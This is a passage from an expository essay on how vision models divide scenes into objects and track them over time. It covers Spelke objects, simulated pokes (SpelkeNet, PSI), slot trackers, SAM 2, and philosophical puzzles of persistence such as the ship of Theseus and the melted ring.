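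Madan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSA*, argue that a hierarchy of meaningful categories can't emerge without supervision, because category names are human constructs. Their model learns to separate foreground from background, one category from another, and individual objects, using annotated masks for 10% of its training pictures. On COCO, its adjusted Rand index for individual objects was 47.1, compared with 37.1 for the best single-level model that had the same share of labels. For foreground and background the scores were 69.0 and 52.2. (The paper's headline gain of 41.5 points is over a model trained without labels.)

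These results show that a few labels can help a great deal, but they don't show that labels are necessary. The things a name covers may have a lot in common even if the name itself is a human invention. The three levels leave out hands and families, so a robot that needed to represent those would require other labels.

### When new data or new actions change the objects

A division into objects can be identifiable and still need revising. If the grandmother wears her ring in every picture, the finger's position determines the ring's, and the rank condition makes them parts of one object. When she leaves the ring on the table, it needs its own latent variables, and they may now count as two objects under the conditions. The earlier model fitted its data correctly, but none of those pictures showed the ring apart from the hand.

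More data can make the division coarser. In the earlier table, the grandmother's head and hand were separate objects while she sat still, and became one object when she started to move around.

Recovering hidden causes also depends on variation. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) gives conditions for recovering latent variables and the causal relations between them. Roughly, the mechanisms that connect the variables have to change enough from one environment to another. A household where the same things always happen together would provide little of the evidence needed.

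A robot can also act in ways that its training data never covered. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) studies when a causal model correctly predicts the effects of actions. In one of its examples, an agent can move to the left or right side of a board, and the left side has three fields. A model that records only the side predicts that going left earns a reward two times in three. This is correct if the agent chooses among the left-hand fields at random. But an agent that always picks the same field could get a reward every time or a penalty every time, depending on the field, so "going left" is too coarse a description of what it does.

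Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that identifying the latent variables isn't enough to ensure correct predictions about actions without assumptions about all possible actions, including those nobody has tried. They call it arbitrary to treat one representation as the true one when a reordered or re-coded version works equally well. Reordering or re-coding doesn't change which objects are represented, but they also argue that valid causal models can exist at different levels of abstraction. A model of the grandmother's hand and a model of the grandmother as a whole could both be correct, so a robot couldn't choose between them on validity alone.

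One option is to let the level of detail change with the task. In an experiment in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), a learner works through several tasks that share some variables, and at every step it chooses how finely to observe the effects of its next intervention.

### What the guarantees are still good for

The conditions suit many physical bodies. Brady and colleagues connect irreducibility to the idea of a Spelke object, a bounded body whose parts move together. Shared colour or texture can also tie a body's parts together. Exact ties between separate things should be uncommon in a large, varied set of photographs. For instance, the apparent brightnesses of cups under one lamp would still vary separately from picture to picture, because cups come in different shades. Reflections and occlusion still violate the 2023 conditions, but a theorem can be a useful guide when its assumptions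 hold only approximately.

Stating the assumptions also makes failures easier to diagnose. If a model puts the ring and the hand in one slot, an engineer can check whether any training pictures show them apart, and collect some if there are none. If there are plenty, the engineer can next examine the model, which may have spare dimensions or a decoder that lets several slots affect the same pixels. A poor mask score would show that there is a problem, but not which of these causes is responsible.

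These checks don't help when a model meets all the assumptions but its user wants the scene divided differently. In the one-lamp example, a model that puts both cups in one slot can have zero reconstruction error and zero compositional contrast, so someone has to know that the cups matter separately to see the problem.

To bring such knowledge in, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that researchers decide which properties they want and ask whether every best solution to the training problem has them, rather than whether a model recovers the true latent variables. For the household robot, one such property might be that the ring always has its own slot. Requiring correct predictions about actions would not be enough, because a representation that maps every picture to 0 meets their definition of a causal representation.

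## Are objects whatever can be moved independently?

One way to choose between possible divisions of a scene without human labels is to push things and see what moves together. When someone lifts a jug, the handle moves with it but the table doesn't. Researchers call a body that passes this test a Spelke object, after the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Her experiments suggest that infants divide up the world roughly this way before they know what most things are.

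### What infants take to be one object

*Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994) describes three principles that seem to guide infants' reasoning about material objects: cohesion, continuity and contact. Spelke includes solidity under continuity, but other researchers often list it separately.

| Principle | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | An object moves as a connected, bounded unit | Lifting a jug lifts its handle but not the table |
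| Continuity | An object follows a connected path through space and time | A spoon can't vanish from the table and appear on a shelf |
| Solidity | Two objects can't be in the same place at once | The spoon can't pass through the lid of a pot |
| Contact | Objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch | A cup stays where it is until something touches it |

Most of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. A researcher shows an infant the same display until the infant looks at it for only half as long as at first, then shows two new displays. Infants usually look longer at the one that seems more different to them, which gives some indication of how they saw the original.

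Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was behind a block. If the two visible ends had moved together, the infants later looked longer at two short pieces than at a complete rod, as if they had seen a single rod. If the rod had stayed still, they looked at both equally. In *Principles of Object Perception*, Spelke (1990) reports that it made no difference whether the moving ends matched in colour and texture, although adults do use such cues.

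In a later experiment, the infants sat in a chair that swung from side to side. They saw one rod if it moved with the chair, even though it then hardly shifted in their view. If the rod stayed still while the chair moved, they showed no sign of seeing one rod. Infants therefore seem to respond to movement in the world and not just to movement across the eye.

Experiments on touch gave similar results. Infants held a ring in each hand under a cloth, and the rings either moved separately or were rigidly joined. The infants later looked longer at a picture of the arrangement they had not felt.

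Studies of infants also provide evidence for the other principles. When an object went behind one screen and came out from behind another without crossing the gap between them, infants reacted as if there were two objects. In another study, infants looked longer when an object that had disappeared behind a screen turned up somewhere it could not have reached by a connected, unobstructed path. In a 1973 experiment on contact, infants saw an object go behind a screen just before another object began to move out from behind it. They later looked longer at a version in which the two objects didn't touch.

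Looking times are indirect evidence, but infants' reaching supports the same conclusion. Von Hofsten and Spelke (1985), in *Object Perception and Object-Directed Reaching in Infancy*, found that five-month-olds reached for groups of surfaces rather than mainly for whichever surfaces were nearer, smaller or moving.

Spelke uses these results to argue against the view, which she attributes to Hume and Wiggins, that people can only pick out objects as members of particular kinds. Young infants know very few kinds, yet they already find some objects. But she accepts that the principles don't divide a scene completely. They don't separate a horse from its rider while the two move together, and three-month-olds treated two touching, motionless objects as one even when they differed in colour and shape. Something else, such as recognising horses and people, has to supply the missing boundaries,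 and infants start to use kinds to count objects only later.

The principles also involve more than grouping whatever moves together. A jug's shadow moves whenever the jug does, but shadows violate the cohesion principle because they merge when they meet and can break apart when they pass from one surface to another (Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke, 1998). Infants also don't apply the contact principle to people, who can affect one another from across a room.

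### From real pushes to simulated ones

A robot can apply the test directly. In 2003, Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had a humanoid robot called Cog sweep its arm across a table until it hit something. The pixels that began to move on contact, excluding those of the arm, gave a rough outline of the object. In *Learning Instance Segmentation by Interaction*, Pathak and colleagues (2018) trained a robot on more than 50,000 attempts to move things so that it could outline unfamiliar objects from a picture. The robot in *RISeg*, by Qian and colleagues (2024), starts with masks from an ordinary segmentation model and makes only two or three small pushes where the masks are uncertain.

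Pushing real objects is slow and can damage them, so *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) simulates the pushes instead. Its model, SpelkeNet, is a 7-billion-parameter transformer trained mainly on internet videos. It describes motion as optical flow, which records how far and in what direction each patch of a picture moves by a later frame. Given a photograph, SpelkeNet predicts a probability for every possible movement v of every patch i. It finds an object in five steps.

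1. **Find somewhere that could move**, unless the user has already chosen a point. The probability of motion at patch i is the total probability of all movements longer than a threshold τ:

 p(i) = Σ Pr(v at i), summed over movements with ‖v‖ > τ

 The input specifies a still camera, so that movement of the camera doesn't count.

2. **Apply a virtual poke.** The method adds a small movement f at the chosen point, as if someone had pushed it there.

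3. **Predict what else moves.** The expected displacement of a patch is the average of its possible movements, weighted by their probabilities given the poke:

 E(i) = Σ Pr(v at i, given f) v

A slower version usually works better. It generates the patches' movements one at a time, so that each depends on the earlier ones, and averages several complete futures produced this way.

4. **Repeat the poke in R directions** and measure how closely each patch follows it:

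 m(i) = (1/R) Σᵣ fᵣ · Eᵣ(i)

5. **Choose a cut-off.** A standard procedure called Otsu's method splits the values of m into a high group and a low group with as little variation as possible inside each. The high group is the mask.

Suppose the method pokes a pot by one unit to the right, left, up and down. The lid moves 0.9 in the same direction each time, so its m is 0.9. A curtain that drifts 0.5 to the right whichever way the pot is poked has an m of (0.5 − 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0. Averaging over several directions thus removes movement unrelated to the poke.

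### How well it works

To test SpelkeNet, Venkatesh and colleagues assembled SpelkeBench, a benchmark of 500 images. They started mostly from photographs that already had annotated masks. They removed the masks for stuff such as sky and ground, and for things that people don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs, then selected a varied set from what was left. They also added some images of robots at work, which they annotated themselves.

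When given a point on each object, SpelkeNet produced masks with a mean overlap of 0.68 with the labelled ones, compared with 0.62 for SAM 2. An earlier method that also used simulated pokes, but predicted only one outcome for each, scored 0.48. SAM 2 often outlined a printed design or a patch of skin instead of the whole object it belonged to.

Some of SpelkeNet's lead may come from how the models were compared. SAM 2 can return several masks for one point, and Venkatesh and colleagues scored the one with the highest confidence. That is fair for a model used without help, but another mask may sometimes have fitted better. The benchmark also counts a mask of just the logo on a bottle as a mistake, although a user might want the logo. Nobody pushed the things in the photographs, so the labels record what people think would move together.

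When the models had to find every object without being given points, SAM 2 had a higher overlap than SpelkeNet (0.68 against 0.57). But SAM 2 produced many masks that matched no labelled object, and its average precision was only 0.11, compared with 0.35 for SpelkeNet.

A photo-editing test gives better evidence that the masks are useful. Software had to move an object in a photograph, and the test included an image of the correct result. With one editing program, the overlap between the moved object and its correct position was 0.78 with SpelkeNet's mask and 0.63 with SAM's. SpelkeNet's masks also gave better results with three other editing programs.

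*Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called PSI. It also has 7 billion parameters, and it learned from 3 million video clips, or about 1.4 trillion tokens (the small pieces into which the model divides its data). Its main scores on SpelkeBench are the same as SpelkeNet's, but the newer paper shows more clearly where the scores come from. Mean overlap rose from 0.59 with one poke to 0.68 with eight pokes, but only to 0.64 when the model generated eight futures from a single poke. A version with 1 billion parameters reached 0.67, so making the model much larger may not add much.

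Adaptive Slot Attention, a slot-based model, scored only 0.25. Venkatesh and colleagues say it doesn't generalise beyond the simple datasets it was trained on, so the result is weak evidence about newer slot models such as FT-DINOSAUR.

PSI can also look for parts that move within an object. If a poke would close a laptop, for example, the patches that move with the poke should belong to the lid. On DragAMove, a benchmark of objects with moving parts, PSI's mean overlap was 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the next best method. With a mean of 0.41, though, many of the masks must still be poor.

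### What changing one thing at a time can identify

Moving something can also provide evidence that a collection of pictures lacks. For example, if the pictures only show a ring on a finger, taking it off shows that the ring can move separately from the finger.

Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning*, study how such changes help when a scene contains several similar objects. Suppose two identical cups stand at positions 2 and 7 along a shelf. The lists (2, 7) and (7, 2) describe the same picture, so no model can work out from the picture which list produced it. In general, if Π puts the objects in a different order, the generator g satisfies

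g(z) = g(Πz),

which means that it has no unique inverse. Most earlier theorems about recovering latent variables assume that it has one.

This is a problem even when a model is given pictures from before and after a change. If a square with four identical balls at its corners makes a quarter turn, the picture looks the same, although every ball has moved to the next corner. A model that lists the balls in order must give the same list for both pictures, so at some point during the turn it has to switch abruptly which ball comes first. Comparing the lists item by item can then misidentify which ball moved.

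Mansouri and colleagues' solution is to give each object a slot and match the slots before comparing them. They train on pairs of pictures in which one property of one object has changed by an amount δ. If ẑᵢ is the description of an object before the change and ẑ′ⱼ a description after it, the model minimises

‖ẑ′ⱼ − (ẑᵢ + δ)‖²

for whichever pair of slots i and j fits best. If someone moves a cup from 7 to 8 and the model lists the new positions as (8, 2), an item-by-item comparison would suggest that the first cup had jumped from 2 to 8. Matching finds that 7 + 1 = 8 fits exactly.

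The method also needs fewer kinds of change because the same network describes every object. Changing one cup's colour therefore helps the model read the colour of the others. With four objects that each have five properties, five kinds of change are enough instead of twenty.

In pictures of four simple shapes, the correlation between the learned and true positions was 0.98. An ordinary network that produced a single list scored 0.21, but it also reached 0.98 when the shapes looked different from one another. This is good evidence that it had failed because the objects were interchangeable. On three-dimensional scenes with five properties per object, Mansouri and colleagues' method scored between 0.89 and 0.92.

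However, their theorem assumes the scene already divides into objects that occupy separate pixels. The changes identify properties such as colour and size, but they don't determine whether the ring and the hand should be one object or two.

### Hiding an object and moving it

Another approach is to hide whole slots from a model during training. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) takes slots from successive video frames and removes some objects from all but the earliest frame. The model has to infer what the missing objects did from the behaviour of the rest, as someone who sees a ball suddenly change direction might conclude that another ball hit it.

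The training helped on CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding solids, but the benefit depended a lot on which encoder produced the slots and how many were hidden. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, hiding four of seven slots raised accuracy from 47.7% to 68.8%. With slots from a different encoder, hiding two raised accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

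The method finds which objects help to predict one another. Despite its name, Nam and colleagues don't claim that it identifies causes. Hiding slots was also the extra training task that Nazirjonov and colleagues used. Together with information about the agent's position, it helped their planner cope with poorer slots. It didn't help when the slots already separated the objects well, so in those tasks, at least, it seems to have made up for poor separation.

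Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, point out that hiding an object changes the model's input but not what happens in the world. They instead run a simulation twice from the same state, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. The model learns to predict the difference between the two outcomes, which must be due to the action.

In one test, Resani and Shi simulated four objects and three irrelevant variables that happened to vary with the action during training. A model that had to apply each action to a single slot chose an irrelevant variable in every test case. When they also trained it on which slot changed first, it chose the right object 99.95% of the time. They changed another setting too, so the extra training may not account for the whole improvement. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) notes the more general problem that a model can predict accurately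 without recovering the causal states behind what it observes.

Resani and Shi gave the model its slots in this test, so the experiment shows how to find the object an action affects but not how to divide a scene into objects. Their method also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. A household robot can't push a cup and also see what would have happened if it had left the cup alone.

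### Moving the things people value

Movement is a good guide to many of the things people care about. A wedding ring comes off a finger in one piece, and a child's toy stays in one piece when someone picks it up. Testing for independent movement doesn't require a word or a dataset category for the thing, so a robot could discover that a ring moves as a unit even if no annotator had ever labelled one. The test also suits practical requests such as "put the jug away", because the robot has to know what else will move when it lifts the jug.

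Hands are a harder case because the grandmother can move her hand while the rest of her stays still, or walk across the room and take it with her. Venkatesh and colleagues use a similar example to explain why SpelkeNet generates several futures. But averaging those futures doesn't show which object someone has in mind.

Suppose a photograph shows her hand with 100 pixels, the rest of her with 900 and the background with 9,000. The hand always follows the poke, the background never does, and the rest of her does in a fraction q of the futures, so the three regions have values of 1, 0 and q. If the cut-off is below q, the mask covers all of her, and the variation left within the two groups of pixels, inside and outside the mask, is 90(1 − q)², measured as a sum of squares. If the cut-off is above q, the mask covers only her hand, and the variation is about 818q². The two are equal when q is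 about 0.25. SpelkeNet's final step would therefore outline the whole grandmother if the rest of her moved with her hand in more than about a quarter of the futures, and otherwise only her hand.

With only 1,000 pixels of background, the change would come at about 0.30 instead. Neither figure depends on whether her family wants the robot to bandage her hand or help her out of a chair.

A plate raises a different problem because it carries its contents. Venkatesh and colleagues say that a robot clearing a table must recognise that a plate and its contents move as a unit, but that a napkin on the plate is a separate thing. Yet lifting the plate moves the napkin as well as the food. The plate differs from the things on it in that moving the plate moves them, while moving one of them usually leaves the plate where it is.

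PSI can represent this difference by estimating, for each pair of objects, how likely each is to move if the other does. The apple might have a 0.9 probability of moving with the plate, and the plate a 0.1 probability of moving with the apple, which suggests that the plate supports the apple. This describes the table better than a single mask, but the model first has to find the plate and the apple separately. The robot also has to know that the family wants to keep the plate and throw away the apple core.

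Fixtures are the hardest case for the idea that objects are whatever can be moved independently. SpelkeBench sensibly leaves out sinks and signs, because it tests whether a model can find things that people normally move. But people also value things they don't intend to move, such as houses and trees. Ordinary videos rarely show a house moving, so a model trained on them may treat the house as part of the background.

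Allowing stronger forces wouldn't solve this. A crew can lift a house off its foundations, but enough force can also pull off the roof, so the roof and walls would count as separate objects. A light push on a tree moves a branch, while digging up the whole tree might kill it. So someone has to decide which forces count, and that decision depends partly on what people already regard as one thing.

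A grave is an even harder case, because its location may be much of what matters to the family. If a robot moved the headstone while mowing the grass, the headstone would count as an object by this test, but the family would still go to the original spot to visit the grave.

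## Does a tracker's "same object" match what it takes for a person or an artifact to persist?

A tracker is a model that follows objects through a video. Most trackers link an object in one frame to an object in the next when the two look alike and are close together. People rely on those cues too, but they also consider what kind of thing the object is and what has happened to it. In a short clip of someone carrying a jug across a kitchen, a tracker's results will usually match people's judgments. They can differ when something breaks, dies or has an exact copy.

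### Carrying a slot from frame to frame

Because slots have no fixed order, a model that runs Slot Attention separately on every frame can put the ring in a different slot each time. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAVi, which avoids this by starting each frame from the previous frame's slots. A small Transformer called the predictor lets the slots exchange information and estimates what each should contain next. Slot Attention then corrects the estimates using the new frame. The slot that held the jug starts out close to the jug's new features, so Slot Attention tends to assign the jug's patches to it again. In SAVi, an object counts as the same one if it stays in the same slot.

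Researchers score tracking by computing FG-ARI over the whole video at once, treating an object's pixels across all frames as one group. On CATER, a set of videos of simple solids, Slot Attention scored 7.3% when run on each frame separately, and SAVi scored 92.8%. Nazirjonov and colleagues used whole-video scores in their planning experiments because they considered consistent slots more important for planning than accurate masks in single frames.

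The penalty for a mix-up depends on when it happens. Suppose a ten-frame video shows two cups, each covering two pixels, and a model outlines both cups perfectly but swaps their slots once. If the swap comes in the last frame, the whole-video score is 0.63. If it comes halfway through, the score is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Scoring each frame separately would give 1 in both cases.

SAVi's training doesn't directly reward keeping an object in one slot. Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, added an objective that does. Their model, Slot Contrast, minimises the following for each slot i:

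−log [ exp(sim(sᵢ, s′ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(sᵢ, s′)/τ) ]

Here sᵢ is the slot in one frame, s′ᵢ is the same slot in the next frame, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. The sum runs over the other slots in the next frame, including those from other videos in the same training batch. Without the other videos, a model could do well just by starting its slots far apart, whatever the video showed. On MOVi-C, whole-video FG-ARI was 49.7 without the objective, 54.8 when the objective compared slots only within each video, and 69.3 when it used the whole batch.

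The objective assumes that slot i holds the same object in both frames. If the slot switched from the ring to a copy of the ring, training would still reward the model for representing the two similarly.

Slot Contrast's predictor, which might be expected to help by learning how objects move, made almost no difference to FG-ARI on YouTube-VIS, a set of ordinary web videos. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, removed it and reused the previous slots, and the score went from 36.6 to 36.3. They then built a method that finds slots afresh in every frame and pairs them with the previous frame's slots, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. This method has no learned parameters for time, yet it raised the adjusted Rand index on MOVi-D from Slot Contrast's 58.0 to 73.7. It did slightly worse than Slot Contrast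 on YouTube-VIS.

These results suggest that slot models identify something as the same object mostly by its resemblance from one frame to the next. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover an object's identity after it goes out of sight and comes back.

### What SAM 2 keeps in memory

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended SAM to video. A user marks an object in one frame, and the model outlines it in the others. It compares each new frame with a memory bank, which holds features from the frames the user marked and from a few recent ones. If the user marks only the first frame, SAM 2 keeps that frame in memory throughout and adds the six most recent, according to *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024). A separate output estimates whether the object is visible, so the model can return no outline while the object is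 hidden, such as when a ring is in a drawer.

The memory bank also stores object pointers, short vectors that summarise the object in each frame. Despite the name, a pointer is closer to a description than to a label that stays with one particular thing. Pistos and Papież (2026), in *Beyond the Encoder*, trained SAM 2 to outline tumours in medical scans and found that its pointers contained information about the type of cancer, although nobody had trained them on that. A ring and its exact copy would presumably have almost identical pointers.

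### Hidden, similar and broken objects

Trackers still have trouble with objects that disappear. Manasyan and colleagues tested Slot Contrast on MOVi-C videos in which objects pass completely out of view. Its new objective raised the mean best overlap (mBO) on those objects from 16% to 21%, which is still low.

In *MOSE* (2023), Ding, Liu and colleagues collected videos of crowded scenes for this purpose. In one video, a player goes out of view and is facing the other way when he reappears. A 2026 competition used a larger version of the dataset, with over 5,000 videos. *Advancing Complex Video Object Segmentation via Tracking-Enhanced Prompt* (2026) describes the winning entry and identifies very small targets and confusion between similar objects as the main obstacles.

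Cutting or breaking an object causes a different problem, because it can change nearly everything about how the object looks. *Breaking the "Object" in Video Object Segmentation* (Tokmakov, Li and Gaidon, 2023) introduced VOST, a set of more than 700 videos of people doing things like breaking eggs and tearing paper. The table shows the average percentage overlap between predicted and correct masks. It includes DAVIS, a set of videos in which objects mostly keep their form, for comparison. DAM4SAM is a version of SAM 2 with extra memory for look-alikes. *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compiled the scores and introduced TubeletGraph.

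| Tracker | VOST, whole video | VOST, last quarter | DAVIS, whole video | DAVIS, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 | 48.4 | 32.4 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| DAM4SAM | 48.8 | 33.6 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| TubeletGraph | 51.0 | 36.9 | 85.6 | 82.5 |

SAM 2.1's errors on VOST are mostly omissions. Over 70% of the pixels it marks are correct, but it marks only 54.5% of the object's pixels. TubeletGraph tries to recover the missing pieces by tracking every region in the video. When a new region appears, TubeletGraph adds it to the object if the two are close together and CLIP gives them similar features. Sun and colleagues explain the similarity test by saying that a chrysalis can turn into a butterfly but not into a bird.

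TubeletGraph's lead is modest. In *Joint Modeling of Feature, Correspondence, and a Compressed Memory* (2023), a model trained on VOST had already reached 52.9 for whole videos and 36.2 for their last quarter. TubeletGraph's result is more impressive because its components were not trained on VOST, but its overlap score is still about half of the maximum.

VOST also depends on a rule about identity. Every part that comes from an object marked in the first frame keeps that object's label. The rule is clear and easy to apply, and it suits a robot that has to sweep up all the pieces of a broken vase. But it counts the fragments as the vase, whereas the owner would probably say she no longer has a vase. A perfect score on VOST would not show that a tracker's labels match people's judgments about what survives.

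### Taking a coffee pot apart

A more informative record would show what became of the object. Gardenal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Taking Apart and Putting Together*, give the example of a moka pot that someone unscrews into three parts and later puts back together. SAM 2.1 may keep one label for everything or drop some of the parts. Their method, TIPO, builds a graph that links the pot to its parts and those parts to the reassembled pot.

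TIPO has to distinguish an object that has come apart from one that something partly hides. Suppose a hand covers the middle of a pen and leaves two visible pieces of equal size. TIPO picks a point on each piece and asks an image model for the object at that point. For each proposed object, it then calculates

(share of the proposed object that the answers cover) × (1 − share of the other pieces that they cover)

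and multiplies the results if there are several proposed objects. If the pen is whole, both answers should cover both pieces, so "one pen" scores 1 and "two things" scores 0. If the pen has snapped and each answer covers only its own piece, "one pen" scores 0.5 and "two things" scores 1. A multimodal language model then looks at the best proposal and some earlier frames, and confirms or rejects the change.

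Gardenal and colleagues tested this on VISTA, a set of 50 videos that together contain 132 disassemblies and 124 assemblies. A predicted change counts as correct only if it has the right number of objects before and after, the right timing, and masks that overlap the correct ones by more than half. The F1 column combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of real changes that the method finds.

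| Method | Underlying tracker | Mask overlap (%) | F1 for changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker alone | SAM 2.1 | 83.1 | – |
| TubeletGraph | SAM 2.1 | 88.1 | 12.5 |
| TIPO | SAM 2.1 | 90.7 | 44.7 |
| Tracker alone | SAM 3 | 87.9 | – |
| TubeletGraph | SAM 3 | 89.4 | 3.3 |
| TIPO | SAM 3 | 91.4 | 42.5 |

The masks overlap well even where the description of what happened is mostly wrong. TubeletGraph does worse with SAM 3, the stronger tracker, because it looks for a change only after the tracker loses something, and SAM 3 loses things less often. TubeletGraph also can't represent assemblies, but TIPO does better than it even when only disassemblies are counted.

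TIPO gives the reassembled moka pot a new label. Most people would say it was the same pot, since they expect a moka pot to be taken apart for washing. The graph contains the history needed to judge that the pot is the same, but no rule for making that judgement.

### The same what?

Wiggins argues that a claim of sameness must be backed by an answer to "the same what?" If a jeweller melts the grandmother's wedding ring, the gold is the same gold as before, but the ring no longer exists. Gold and rings have different persistence conditions, so whether "it" has survived depends on whether "it" means the gold or the ring.

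Some kind terms, such as "child", apply for only part of a thing's life. A child who grows up still exists, and on Wiggins's view the more basic kind, human being, settles which changes she can survive. TubeletGraph's rule about the chrysalis is a rough version of this idea, but a threshold on CLIP similarity measures how alike two regions are and doesn't specify which changes a butterfly or a ring can survive.

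Infants seem to track objects before they make much use of what kind of thing an object is. In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) showed infants a toy, such as a duck, that came out from one side of a screen and went back behind it. A different toy, such as a ball, then did the same on the other side. The researchers then removed the screen to reveal either one toy or two. Twelve-month-olds looked longer than expected when there was only one, as if they had inferred that there must be two. Ten-month-olds did not, unless they had seen both toys together at the start.

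Ten-month-olds thus relied on where the toys were and largely ignored the difference between a duck and a ball, whereas feature-matching trackers depend mainly on how things look. However, in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) used simpler displays and found that younger infants could use differences in appearance.

Adults disagree about whether some things persist even when they know all the facts. In the ancient puzzle of the ship of Theseus, the Athenians replace a ship's planks one by one until none is original. Thomas Hobbes added that someone might save the old planks and build a second ship from them. The repaired ship has the better claim to be the original if persistence depends on a continuous history of the same form, while the second ship does if it depends on the material.

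Rose, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2020), in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, asked nearly 3,000 people in 22 countries about a version of the story. They concluded that people use both criteria and give them different weights. If so, an AI system couldn't settle every case by finding a single rule that everybody follows.

### When is it the same person?

The question is even harder for people. John Locke imagined a prince's mind entering a cobbler's body, and thought the result would be the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler. Psychological accounts of personal identity follow Locke and base a person's survival on connections such as memory, intention and character. Bodily accounts base it on the survival of the body or the living organism. Eric Olson, for example, argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is an organism, which can survive losing all its memories.

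The two kinds of account could give different answers about a grandmother with severe dementia. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked relatives of people with degenerative diseases how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character, such as a loss of honesty or compassion, had the largest effect on their answers, and memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

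These answers are hard to interpret because "she isn't the same person" may just mean that she has changed a great deal. A husband who says this may keep visiting her every day, which suggests he still believes she is his wife. The study is better evidence about which changes damage a relationship than about which changes a person can survive.

### Why a perfect copy isn't good enough

Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom, who ran the copying-machine experiments with children's bedtime toys, also showed six-year-olds a metal cup or spoon and a supposed copy of it. They told some children that the original was special because it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II, and others because it was made of silver. Children who heard about the Queen often valued the original more than the copy, while those who heard about the silver showed no such preference, presumably because a perfect copy would contain just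 as much silver.

The children's preference for the original therefore depended on whether they valued the thing for its history or for properties that a copy would share.

G. A. Cohen defends this kind of attachment in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argues that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. In his view, someone who cares only about the total amount of value treats particular things as containers for it. He distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular thing it is from valuing it for its connection with oneself, as he valued an old eraser that he had used throughout his career and didn't want to replace. The grandmother values her ring mainly for its connection with her. Cohen accepts that other considerations can outweigh these reasons for keeping things.

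In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit questions how much identity matters for persons. He imagines surgeons putting each half of a woman's brain into a new body, producing two people who both remember her life. She can't be identical to both, since they are two different people. But Parfit thinks this outcome would be about as good for her as ordinary survival, so he concludes that what matters is psychological continuity, not identity itself. His argument is hard to apply to the ring, because it has no memories or plans to pass on.

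Suppose the grandmother puts her ring in a box before washing up, and someone swaps it for an exact copy while the lid is closed. When the box opens, a tracker that matches features will find a perfect match. In the method of Li, Zhao and colleagues, the copy's similarity to the earlier view of the ring would be 1. If the original were also on the table with a new scratch, its similarity might be 0.95, so the copy would be the better match.

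The copy might fool the grandmother too, but she would be mistaken by her own standard, and she would want her ring back if she learned of the swap. A perfect match cannot be an error under the tracker's matching rule. An annotator could mark it as one, but only if they knew about the swap from a source other than the images.

### Cases that pull in both directions

A tracker can also report that something has survived when people would say it hasn't. If the grandmother dies in her chair, a tracker can keep following her outline because each frame looks almost the same as the last. On a psychological account, she no longer exists. Olson reaches the same conclusion because he holds that an organism ceases to exist when it dies. Some other philosophers think the body in the chair is the same body that was alive an hour earlier. Her family might accept that and still distinguish the body from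 her. They would want someone to treat the body with respect, but a household robot should stop making her lunch.

A robot can make the opposite error with a relative who has been away for years. Suppose a grandson leaves at six and comes home at 26. If the robot has only stored a view of him as a child, he may match it poorly, and a six-year-old neighbour could match it better. His grandmother can accept that he is the same person because she knows how people age and he can tell her things only he would know.

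Different trackers can give different results for the melted ring. A tracker that relies on the ring's shape will mark it as gone, and the grandmother would also say it was gone. A tracker that perfectly followed VOST's labelling rule would keep marking the gold as the ring.

Two methods from tracking research would give different answers about the ship of Theseus. If a camera watches the whole repair, a frame-to-frame tracker will probably stay with the ship in the harbour, because replacing one plank hardly changes how it looks. VOST's rule labels the parts that came from the original object, so it would label the old planks and the ship that someone builds from them. The two methods roughly correspond to the two criteria that Rose and colleagues found in people's judgements, but neither method can weigh one criterion against the other.

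### Would longer memory and more evidence help?

An engineer might reply that these failures come from short memories and poor evidence. Seven frames is very little memory for following a person over 20 years. A household system could keep photographs from every year, record who had opened the box, read an engraving inside the ring, and ask people what they had seen.

This reply is convincing for the absent grandson and the hidden swap. In both cases, the tracker lacks a fact that the right record would supply. A camera inside the box would have recorded the swap, even though the rings look exactly alike.

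More memory doesn't necessarily make a tracker better. *RMem* (2024), tested mainly on VOST, reports that restricting the memory bank improved tracking. DAM4SAM's extra memory for look-alikes added only 0.4 points to SAM 2.1's score on VOST. These results come from particular designs and short videos, so they don't rule out a better way of using a long record.

The reply works less well for the corpse, the repaired ship and the melted ring. Even a complete, unobstructed video of each would not settle the disagreement, because people disagree about which changes a thing can survive.

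A system could try to learn persistence conditions from people's judgements. TIPO already uses a language model to check whether a proposed change took place, which raised its F1 from 36.7 to 44.7 with SAM 2.1. A natural next step would be to ask a language model whether a ring survives melting. For common cases, the model would probably give the same answer as most people. For the ship, people weigh form and material differently, so the system would have to be told whose judgement to follow.

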